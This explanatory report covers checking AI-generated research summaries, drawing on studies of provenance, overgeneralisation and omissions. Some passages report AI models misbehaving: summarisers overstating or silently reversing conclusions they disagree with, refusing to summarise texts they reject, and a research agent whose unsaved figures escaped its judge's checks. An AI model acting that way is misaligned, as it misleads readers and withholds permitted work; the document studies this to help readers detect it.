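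In the summaries for cancer patients, the main factual problems concerned time. Some largely accurate summaries had wrong dates or put events in the wrong order. Longer summaries scored somewhat higher for usefulness but not for factual correctness, so more detail wasn't a sign of accuracy. The quality scores measured largely separate things, so a good score on one was a poor guide to the others. However, a language model, Mistral, gave most of these scores.

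Data extraction has a similar gap between easy and hard items. In the test by Bianchi and colleagues, Elicit was much better at extracting the number of participants than treatment effects.

#### An agent with sound headline numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a possible example in their study of papers by AI research agents. They ran their provenance checker and also looked at the scores from the benchmark's own judge, a language model. The judge rated the agent running Claude Opus 5.5 highly. The agent met an average of 93% of the integrity criteria across the eight of its papers that the checker also processed.

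The judge applied only about 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced to the files, so it examined just a few headline numbers. The Opus 5.5 agent failed 14% of these criteria, while agents that never passed the integrity review failed between 39% and 58%. But the checker could assess 1,206 numbers in the eight papers, about 150 each, and it certified only 14% of them, about the same rate as for the agents that the judge scored poorly.

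A presence check would have missed the difference, because 99% of the agent's numbers appeared somewhere in its files. The researchers suggest that the agent gets its headline numbers right but many of its other numbers are as hard to trace as those of weaker agents. They call this a hypothesis because they haven't labelled a large enough sample of the agent's numbers by hand. When they read 14 of the uncertified numbers, they found two explanations. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences full of other numbers, and the agent had calculated others while writing and never saved them.

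The 14% is a lower limit on how many of the agent's numbers are traceable, since the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers overall. The fraction it certifies may also differ between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no such difference in their labelled sample, but the checker certified 76% of the numbers from the OpenAI agent astra-6, so it must have recognised well over half of that agent's traceable numbers. Some of the gap between the agents could therefore come from how they write and label their results, although the astra-6 figure is based on only four papers.

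The wider comparison, which covered 99 papers, gave a less striking result. The rank correlation between the judge's integrity score and the share of numbers the checker certified was 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Papers that scored well with the judge were only slightly more likely to have traceable numbers throughout.

The judge's approval is uncertain. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same criteria, it passed 12, while the original judge passed six. The percentages don't apply to ordinary summaries, which contain far fewer numbers than these papers and have a readable source. But readers of summaries also tend to check the headline numbers, which a model is most likely to get right.

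#### A perfect score on easy questions

A trial of AI-assisted data extraction shows that easy questions can produce a perfect score. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, had five reviewers at a Japanese hospital centre summarise papers on mpox, a viral disease. The reviewers had a summary from OpenAI's o3 model for nine of the 20 tasks and only the paper for the other 11. The trial mainly tested whether the model saved time, and accuracy was 100% with and without the summaries.

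The score is for the forms the reviewers submitted, not for o3's output. One specialist, the paper's first author, judged whether each submitted summary conveyed the article's intended meaning. Even nine correct results out of nine would be compatible with an error rate of up to 28%, by the formula for clean checks.

Challener and O'Horo criticised this trial in their letter because an abstract was enough to fill in every field. They used the limit of 10,000 characters per paper to reconstruct what o3 received of the four papers in the published data. Two were narrative reviews with no results section. For the third, the text o3 received stopped partway through the results, and for the fourth it stopped at the heading of the first table.

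They also found mistakes in a submission that had counted as accurate. It described a study of the mpox vaccine JYNNEOS and gave the start of enrolment as 19 April 2022, but the correct date, 19 August, is in the study's title. It also reported 309 vaccinated patients. Those 309 were the study's cases, people with mpox, whom the researchers compared with people without it.

The letter doesn't state whether that reviewer had the model's help, so the errors may be human. They still undermine the perfect score, because the assessor accepted a wrong date and a misattributed number. A reader who sees "100% accurate" should find out which details the researchers tested and how strictly before applying the figure to anything else.

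### A mismatch that exposed a false claim

A mismatch can reveal a false claim even when the claim sounds well sourced. Brodzinski, who writes about software development, describes a case in *Check Your F**cking Sources, People!* An article about AI in programming cited a study that the software company SmartBear ran at Cisco. According to the article, programmers reviewing a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, detect 87% of defects when it is under 100 lines but only 28% when it is over 1,000.

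The article's link led to a second article, which linked to a third that didn't mention the study. Neither page contained the two detection rates. Brodzinski then found and read the study, which doesn't give either rate and has hardly any data on changes of over 1,000 lines.

CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, a summary by the people who carried out the study, reports that it covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. The study's main measure was defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines, rather than a detection rate. A detection rate is the share of all defects that reviewers found, so calculating one also requires the number they missed. If reviewers find ten defects in 1,000 lines, the density is 10, but the detection rate is 83% if the code had 12 defects and 25% if it had 40. A reader could have doubted the claim from the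 study's design, before searching for any number.

Searching for "87%" would have been misleading, because the number does appear in the study. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes the relevant sentence: when reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases. That figure is about reading speed, not the size of the change, and it is a share of reviews, not of defects. The false claim may have come from it, or the match may be a coincidence. RhodeCode's *Code Review*, a list of advice for programmers, contains the same sentence, so people can also find the number without the rest of the study.

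The false version also appears in Octopus Review's *AI Made Your PRs 33% Bigger. Reviews Got Worse*, a blog post by a company with a code-review tool. The post gives the same two detection rates without naming a study for them. A reader who compared the article with the post would find that the rates match exactly, but one text may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third. To check the rates, the reader would need to compare either text with the study.

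The mismatch shows that the claim has no basis in its stated source, but not how the claim got into the article. Brodzinski concludes that an AI made the numbers up and that nobody checked them, but he is guessing. The article's author could have copied them from another website or misremembered the study.

The mismatch also doesn't show that the article's general point is false. The study did find that defect density drops sharply once a change exceeds about 200 lines, though the false percentages made this finding look far more precise than it is. The researchers treat the drop as a sign that reviewers miss more in large changes, and they advise against reviewing more than 400 lines at once. Brodzinski writes in his first post that the study doesn't make this claim explicitly or directly, which understates what the study says. In a later post, *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI*, he cites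 the study as evidence that reviewers start to overlook problems above 200 lines.

The mismatch should most lower trust in the article's other statistics. Two percentages have no basis in the linked pages, and the others may have come from the same process. The author's own opinions and experiences didn't come from that process, so the mismatch is weaker evidence against them.

### A correct number from an unsound study

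A match can mislead even when the summary accurately reflects its source. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint, a paper that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory, with the order in which teams got it chosen at random. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

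Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited the paper, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that, after an internal review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper or in the veracity of the research. It asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. MIT didn't disclose the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy, so the statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data.

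An AI-generated summary of the preprint could report 1,018 scientists, 44% more materials and 39% more patents, and every number would match the paper. The number of scientists is in both the abstract and the introduction. The summary would also pass a provenance check, because it would attach each number to the same result as the paper does. It would be faithful to the paper, but a reader who took the matches as support for the findings would be misled.

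Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A model copies the figure 1,018 equally well whether or not the scientists and the data were real, so the likelihood ratio for the soundness of the study is 1, and further matches don't change that. The same is true of details that make a study look well run. A summary could exactly copy the reference number that the preprint gives for its survey's ethics approval. Yet The Atlantic has added an editor's note to *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), its podcast episode about the paper, reporting that arXiv removed the preprint because of concerns about the data and "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements" (ethics review).

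Neither a reader nor a model can discover this from a copy of the paper downloaded before MIT's statement. Finding it takes a separate search for the paper's title with words such as "withdrawn" or "retracted". For a preprint, the reader should also look for a later version, since the numbers may have changed. The search takes about as long as checking a sample size, and it is worth doing even when every number in the summary is correct.

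## Why correct details do not establish an interpretation

A summary can report every number correctly and still be wrong about what a study means. The following trial and its summary are invented. The source reads:

> We randomised 212 adults with knee osteoarthritis at one hospital, 106 to the drug and 106 to a placebo. We excluded people with kidney disease. After six weeks, pain on a 100-point scale had fallen by 21 points in the drug group and 14 in the placebo group. Among patients under 60, who made up half of each group, pain fell by 24 and 17 points. Among older patients, it fell by 18 and 11. Nineteen people stopped taking the drug because of nausea, and four stopped taking the placebo. The drug reduced pain in this sample, but we do not know whether the effect lasts.

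The summary reads:

> In a trial of 212 adults with knee osteoarthritis, pain fell by 21 points over six weeks with the drug and by 14 points with a placebo. The drug works best in people under 60, whose pain fell by 24 points, compared with 18 points in older people. It relieves pain and should be offered to people with the condition.

Every number matches the source and describes the right group, so the summary would pass both a presence check and a provenance check. But the researchers wrote only that the drug "reduced pain in this sample". The summary presents this as a general fact and adds a recommendation that isn't in the source. Whether doctors should offer the drug depends on how much the extra pain relief matters to patients, how many of them feel sick and how well other treatments work.

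### How often models broaden conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full clinical articles. Two coders classed a text's conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

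- a generic statement, which applies a finding to a whole category without a number or a word such as "some" ("parental warmth is protective")
- the present tense, where the past tense would limit the result to the people studied
- a recommendation, where a description would only report what happened

Authors also write in these ways, so the researchers compared how often summaries and abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had one, compared with 93 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries of the same abstracts under the worst of three prompts, an excess of 73 percentage points. The excess ranged from 26 to 73 points for the three worst models (LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) and from −1 to 20 points for Claude models, none of which differed significantly from the abstracts.

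For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, which is a probability of about 68%, a little over twice as high. The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but no Claude model. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and university press offices might have done worse.

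Asking models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.9 times those with a plain request for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its excess of generalised conclusions fell from 11 points to 4. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero lowered the odds by 76%, but most chat apps don't let users change it.

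The count includes both serious and trivial changes. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery, which would mislead few people. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that whether such a change is a mistake depends on the purpose of the summary.

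Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts but didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were true. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The figure is correct, but the press release changes what it describes, because a conclusion can be broader than its source and still be accurate. A reader who checked only the number would miss this change.

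### Newer models

Those models all date from before mid-2025. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which tested seven systems that read many sources and write long reports with citations. The paper calls a conclusion smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. A language model scored each main conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table gives the results for the five commercial systems.

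| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These percentages may be too high. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. The task is also harder than summarising one paper, because the sources may conflict. Even so, the results don't suggest that newer models have stopped overstating conclusions, and the Claude models' good record in 2025 doesn't extend to this task.

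One of the other systems, an open research agent called QUEST, made the same kind of error as the summary of the knee trial. In its conclusions, it often reported the sources' details correctly but overstated how widely the findings applied.

Part of the problem was that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, with both relying on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone was much less effective. A user who wants a careful summary should therefore supply the whole paper and ask for conclusions no stronger than the results, rather than just asking for accuracy.

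Such requests can also lead a model to understate claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from older computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Two doctoral students compared its changes with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% of claims and retracted almost none. No model added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text. The study tested rewriting rather than summarising, but its results are a reason to check whether a summary makes weaker claims than its source, as well as whether it makes stronger ones.

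### Possible causes

Researchers have several explanations for why models broaden conclusions, none of them well tested. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may be the cause. If raters prefer confident answers that seem widely useful, a model learns to produce them and to leave out qualifications. Scientists also overgeneralise in their own papers, so models may have learned to do so from their training text.

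Models also seem to give generic statements more weight than people do. In *Generics in science communication* by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), 432 people rated one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 chats each. Some participants saw a conclusion as a generic statement, while others saw it in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The table shows how broadly each group thought the generic statements applied, on a five-point scale.

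| Group | Difference from lay readers' rating |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 |

ChatGPT-5 also rated the generic statements about one point more credible than lay readers did. When asked for the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size, it chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 chats. Only 19 of the 345 people who expressed a preference chose that wording, and most preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

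If a model rates generic statements as broader and more credible, it may write more of them. But rating sentences is a different task from summarising papers. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the generic wording in only two of its 50 chats, although DeepSeek had been among the worst models in the 2025 study.

Another possible cause is that models often have only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, the sections differed little. A model that relies on the abstract may therefore miss a more cautious account of the same result in the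 discussion.

Thelwall used one model and one publisher's journals, and didn't test any summaries. Relying on abstracts also can't be the whole explanation, because models in the 2025 study produced conclusions broader than those in the abstracts and broadened the conclusions of articles they had in full.

Sometimes a model changes a conclusion because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) tested this with pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the versions it would accept, but only 67% of the versions it would reject. Some models weakened "confirmed" to "claims", and some reversed the claim without telling the reader. On safety-related topics, Claude refused to summarise about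 47% of the versions it would reject, which a reader would at least notice.

Many of the rejected claims were false or harmful, so these rates don't apply to ordinary papers. On political and moral questions and unsettled science, every model was faithful at least 87% of the time when asked directly for a summary. The risk is greatest when a paper contradicts accepted knowledge, and the reader should then check that the summary hasn't reversed the paper's conclusion.

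### How far a source can settle an interpretive claim

Some interpretive claims are much easier to check than others. The summary of the knee trial contains three kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the source can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement of an author's conclusion | "It relieves pain" | What the authors concluded and how they qualified it |
| Inference from several passages | "The drug works best in people under 60" | Usually, whether the passages together support the claim |
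| Judgement of importance or theme | It "should be offered" | Only what evidence there is on each side |

A summary that accurately restates a paper can still mislead if the paper overstates its results. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) examines spin, which is presenting results in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. It focuses on the conclusions of cancer trials because spin is most common there. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes claims from machine-learning papers, retrieves evidence from the body of each paper and scores how far each claim goes beyond that evidence. A reader can make the same comparison by checking the paper's conclusion against its main results table before checking the summary against the conclusion.

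### Checking a restated conclusion

A reader can check a restatement by comparing the summary's sentence word by word with the paper's own conclusion. The table lists six things to compare. The examples for population and comparison come from the knee trial, and the others are real changes that AI systems made.

| What to compare | In the source | In the AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults at one hospital, without kidney disease | "People with the condition" |
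| Tense | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Quantifiers | Some models of one type need less computing in particular comparisons | Models of this type need "substantially fewer parameters" |
| Hedges | A training method can reduce a problem | It "fundamentally resolves" the problem |
| Causal verbs | Each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" |
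| Comparisons | Pain fell by 21 points, against 14 with a placebo | "It relieves pain" |

The tense and causal-verb examples come from the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected, and the quantifier and hedge examples come from the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues scored.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overclaiming as overstating a claim's scope, certainty or exclusivity, and notes that no dedicated measure of it exists. Overstated exclusivity is easy to overlook. Words such as "only", "best" and "the key factor" rule out alternatives that the source may support. In one of the scored reports, for example, an AI system recommended using flexible methods rather than freezing parts of a model to protect what it has already learned, although the cited papers contained evidence that freezing also works.

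The reader then has to decide which differences matter. A useful test is whether the summary's sentence could be false while the source's is true. "It relieves pain" could be false even if the drug reduced pain in these 212 patients, because it might do nothing for patients with more severe disease. The causal claim could be false too, because people with healthier habits may also be richer or younger, and those differences could explain their lower risk.

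Peters and colleagues found that lay readers thought past-tense conclusions applied almost as broadly as generic ones, so changing "relieves" to "relieved" would do little to stop a reader from overgeneralising. Naming the people studied ("in 212 patients at one hospital") is clearer.

A qualification may also appear outside the paper's final sentence. Before deciding that the summary goes too far or not far enough, the reader should check the limitations, usually near the end of the discussion.

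### Checking an inference from several passages

The claim that the drug works best in people under 60 is based on two correct numbers, a 24-point fall in pain among younger patients who took the drug and an 18-point fall among older ones. But pain also fell more in younger patients who took the placebo, by 17 points compared with 11. The drug's benefit over the placebo was therefore 7 points in both groups (24 − 17 and 18 − 11), so the trial provides no evidence that age affects how well the drug works.

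An inference of this sort can be checked in three steps:

1. Split the claim into the statements it depends on. Here they are the drug's benefit in younger patients, its benefit in older patients and the difference between the two.
2. Find the passage for each statement, and confirm that the numbers measure the same thing.
3. Look for evidence for the combination itself. If the source never compares the two groups or tests the two treatments together, the inference is the model's own.

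Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems often combined separately supported findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. One report stated that three techniques together would keep a very large AI model fast. Each citation would have passed a check, because the sources showed that each technique could cut the cost of running a model in some settings. But no source had tested all three together, and each technique can add delays of its own.

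Models also seem weakest at such claims. When Liu and colleagues checked the claims in summaries against outside sources, human-written summaries were more reliable than those by five leading models, particularly where a claim required reasoning or synthesis. Yet human raters scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human writers for coherence. Smooth connections between sentences are therefore not evidence of sound reasoning. Words such as "because", "therefore" and "overall" often introduce an inference, so they are good places to start checking.

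### Judgements of importance and theme

Matching a summary to a passage in its source cannot settle whether a finding is the most important in a paper, whether a theme sums up a set of interviews or whether doctors should offer a drug. Competent readers of the same source can disagree on these judgements. A checker can instead list the evidence for and against each one.

Singha Roy and colleagues automated this approach. For each conclusion, one language model searches every cited document for supporting passages, and another searches for passages that limit or contradict it. The system then groups the passages by topic.

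One report concluded that AI image generators built from discrete tokens, as language models are, were more promising than those that use diffusion. It cited a paper on Emu3, a token-based model, that reported that people preferred Emu3's images to those of a diffusion model. But Emu3 scored lower on a standard test, according to a table in the same paper. A reader who looked only for supporting evidence would have stopped at the preference result.

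The researchers also gave the passages to Luna and Sonnet 5 and asked for a new draft, which raised the reports' scores on criteria written by experts by 4 and 12 points, respectively. Using the full documents, which were five to ten times as long as the passages, raised the scores by 4 and 10 points.

A reader can do the same by hand. For the recommendation in the knee trial, the supporting evidence is the extra 7 points of pain relief. The evidence against it includes the 19 people who stopped because of nausea, the short follow-up and the lack of a comparison with other painkillers. For a theme in interviews, the reader can collect quotations that fit and quotations that don't. The reader can also check that the quotations come from the whole dataset and not just the opening pages, where Copilot found most of its themes in the test by Jowsey and colleagues. If a thorough search finds no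 contrary passage, the judgement is better supported but not proven.

A second reader can show how much a verdict depends on the person making it. In a study by Singha Roy and colleagues, two people independently scored 73 conclusions on the same written scale. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. Readers can therefore be expected to differ by a point often, but a gap of two points or more is unusual enough to discuss. The second reader should see the source and the claim before hearing the first reader's opinion.

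Asking the same model again isn't an independent check, because a model can repeat a wrong interpretation consistently. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question repeatedly to see whether errors would show up as disagreement between the answers. On a set of invented financial texts, all the model's answers had the same meaning in 99% of the cases where it had hallucinated. The figure was 39% on a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions.

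### Finding what the summary left out

Each check so far starts from a sentence in the summary, so none of them can find an omission. A summary consisting of one correct sentence would pass every check, however much it left out. Random sampling doesn't help either, since it draws only from claims in the summary.

Many overgeneralisations begin as omissions. If a model deletes "in this sample" from the conclusion of the knee trial, every remaining word is in the source, but the claim now covers everyone. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the conditions under which a finding holds are part of the finding, so a summary without them reports a different one. They express the value of a summary of length L as

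V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L)

Here R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can safely act on the summary, and C is the attention needed to read it. Shortening a summary lowers C, so the value rises at first. Once the summary is too short to include the conditions, U drops sharply and so does the value. The formula illustrates the argument and isn't based on measurements.

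Where U drops depends on the reader's question. "A trial of a drug for knee pain, with a positive result" is enough for someone deciding whether to read the paper, but not for someone deciding whether to take the drug. Spitale and Germani worry most about summaries that people write for the first purpose and later use for the second, although they acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked this with AI-generated text.

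To find omissions, the reader has to work in the opposite direction, from the source to the summary:

1. List the source's main points before rereading the summary. In a trial, these are the main outcome in every group, any harms, results that showed no effect, and the limitations. Most of them are in the abstract, the main results table and the end of the discussion.
2. Mark each point as present, partly present or missing in the summary.
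3. For each missing point, decide whether it would change what the reader believes or does.

| Main point of the knee trial | In the summary | Would it change a reader's mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain fell by 7 points more than with a placebo | Partly: both figures, but not the difference | Possibly, because 21 looks much larger than 7 |
| Nausea made 19 of 106 people stop the drug, against 4 of 106 on placebo | Missing | Yes, for anyone deciding whether to take it |
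| The trial excluded people with kidney disease | Missing | Yes, for people with kidney disease |
| All patients came from one hospital | Missing | Yes, if patients elsewhere are different |
| Nobody knows whether the effect lasts | Partly: "over six weeks" | Yes, because the condition is long-term |

The last column requires judgement, so two readers may fill it in differently. A standard checklist reduces the risk of forgetting a whole category. *Gavel* (2026) evaluates summaries using checklists that cover the populations the findings apply to, the limits on their generalisability and how up to date the evidence is. A short summary can't cover every item, and leaving out a minor one isn't an error.

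Links to the source make omitted context easier to recover if they lead to the right passage. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models used as research agents in which more than 94% of links worked, but the linked source supported the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time. Even a good link covers only what the summary mentions, so a reader of the knee trial's summary, which omits nausea, would have no link to follow for it.

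### What correct details can still contribute

Checking details offers some protection against broad conclusions. If a summary gives the correct sample size and setting, a reader can see that "It relieves pain" is based on 212 people at one hospital and give it less weight. The reader can also use the sample size to estimate how much chance could have affected the results. For a percentage in a group of n people, the margin of error is at most about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for the 106 people in each arm.

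Readers' ability to discount a broad conclusion seems to depend on their expertise. In the study of generic statements, psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the statements more narrowly than lay readers did, but experts in other subjects did not differ significantly from lay readers. This evidence is indirect because participants saw single sentences without a sample size. But it suggests that many people who use summaries of unfamiliar research would struggle to discount overly broad conclusions themselves.

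A sample size can also make a broad claim look safer than it is. The margin of error covers only chance variation. If the trial had 20,000 patients from the same hospital, its margin of error would be close to zero, but it would still provide no evidence about people with kidney disease.

The other argument for checking details is that many interpretive errors depend on a factual one. A reader can refute "The drug works best in people under 60" by looking up the two placebo figures. A causal verb is suspect if the methods section shows that the treatment was not randomly assigned. Whether a drug is "safe" depends partly on the number of side effects, and whether a finding applies to "people with the condition" depends on whom the study excluded. A reader who checks the details the conclusion relies on will therefore catch more interpretive errors than one who checks only the sample size.

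Spitale and Germani also concede that the realistic alternative to an imperfect summary is often reading nothing. A reader with five minutes could sensibly use them to check the group, the comparison and the main harm behind one conclusion. Those checks won't settle whether to offer the drug, because two doctors could accept every figure in the knee trial and still disagree if one gives more weight to the pain relief and the other to the nausea.

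## Who runs the check, and when

The work a check takes, and the number of errors it leaves, depend on who does it and when. A reader or author can check the finished summary, a person can verify each item that a model extracts, or software can check each number as a model writes it.

| Arrangement | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| A reader or author checks the finished summary | A few minutes (an estimate) | Unknown |
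| A person verifies each extracted item | 41 minutes less per study than people working alone | 9.0% of items |
| Software checks each number during writing | About a fifth more steps for the AI writer | No planted errors, but 2 of 16 natural errors in a separate test |

These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which arrangement is best. The last two rows come from tests of data extraction and of papers written by AI agents, not ordinary summaries.

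### Authors' checklists for finished summaries

Researchers know their own studies better than readers of a summary do. Veletsianos (2025), in *Simple Checklists to Verify the Accuracy of AI-Generated Research Summaries*, proposes that researchers who share AI-generated audio or video summaries of their papers complete a checklist and publish it with the summary. The checklist has a ten-item version for academics and a six-item version for the public. Both include the name of the AI tool, the date, a link to the paper, and space for any problems the author noticed.

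The items in the academic version differ in how far the paper can settle them.

| What settles the item | Items |
|---|---|
| Mostly a passage in the paper | The research purpose or questions, the study design, and the results (with no fabricated data) |
| A passage and some judgement | Proper use of key terms, inclusion of major limitations |
| Mostly judgement | Conclusions limited to the study's scope, fair treatment of theories and methods, clear context, no significant omissions, a tone consistent with the paper |

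A paper may list six limitations, for example, but the author has to decide which of them are major.

No checklist item mentions the sample size. The closest one, in the public version, is whether the summary includes "what we studied and who participated". An author could also tick "no fabricated data" after finding every number somewhere in the paper, even if the summary applies one to the wrong group. Anyone adapting the checklists could add an item on whether each number describes the right people and result.

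Authors can judge well whether a summary captures what they meant, but they may be less good at noticing exaggeration, since scientists also overgeneralise in their own papers. Veletsianos calls the checklists a starting point and reports no test of whether they reduce errors. A tick shows that the author claims to have checked an item, but not how carefully.

He expects the work to take a few minutes. If a check takes five minutes, one check by the author replaces the 50 hours it would take 600 viewers of the video to each run their own.

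Some publishers post AI summaries themselves, so authors don't always get the chance to check them. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* describes one such case. Another researcher, who studies the ecological effects of bushfires, reported similar mistakes in a summary of his paper, but the journal's editorial department never replied.

### How often readers check

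If nobody has checked a summary before publication, readers have to catch its errors, and most of them don't look at the sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which about 300 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. The answers were at most three sentences and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations picked at random from those for other people's questions.

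Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Some of these checks may have involved no more than hovering over a citation to see its web address.

Citations raised people's trust in ChatGPT's answers even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. ChatGPT hadn't used even the relevant citations to produce its answers. The researchers found them afterwards by searching Google for the text of each answer.

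Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check when they already have doubts. But some participants may have lost trust because of what they found, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't seem to change the habit much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Even ChatGPT's references, which the students used most, had a click rate of only about 12%. Yet the students rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the larger experiment.

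#### A survey figure with the wrong group

People report more checking in surveys, though they may overstate it. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use AI chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers the same survey, gives 4% across 27 countries and regions, but that is a share of all respondents. Only about 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%, so the two figures are consistent.

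The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* combines figures for two different groups in one sentence. It reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources." A reader would naturally conclude that only 4% of active users click through, when the survey found about 40%. The 4% figure is in the Reuters Institute's text, so it would pass a presence check but fail a provenance check.

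#### Reasons for trusting a summary

The reasons people give for trusting AI answers have little to do with whether a particular answer is correct. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, people mentioned speed, convenience and the amount of information that AI brings together. Many also said they verify answers, especially about health or politics.

Good writing is a poor guide too. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people, most with doctorates, rated abstracts of machine-learning papers. They couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a model had written, but their beliefs about this affected their ratings. They gave the highest ratings to human-written abstracts that a model had edited and the lowest to abstracts written entirely by the model, though the model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old.

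Researchers also tend to trust references until something looks wrong. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers didn't check references thoroughly. The reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also assumed that citations were sound, though one expected that finding a mistake would change their view of the whole paper.

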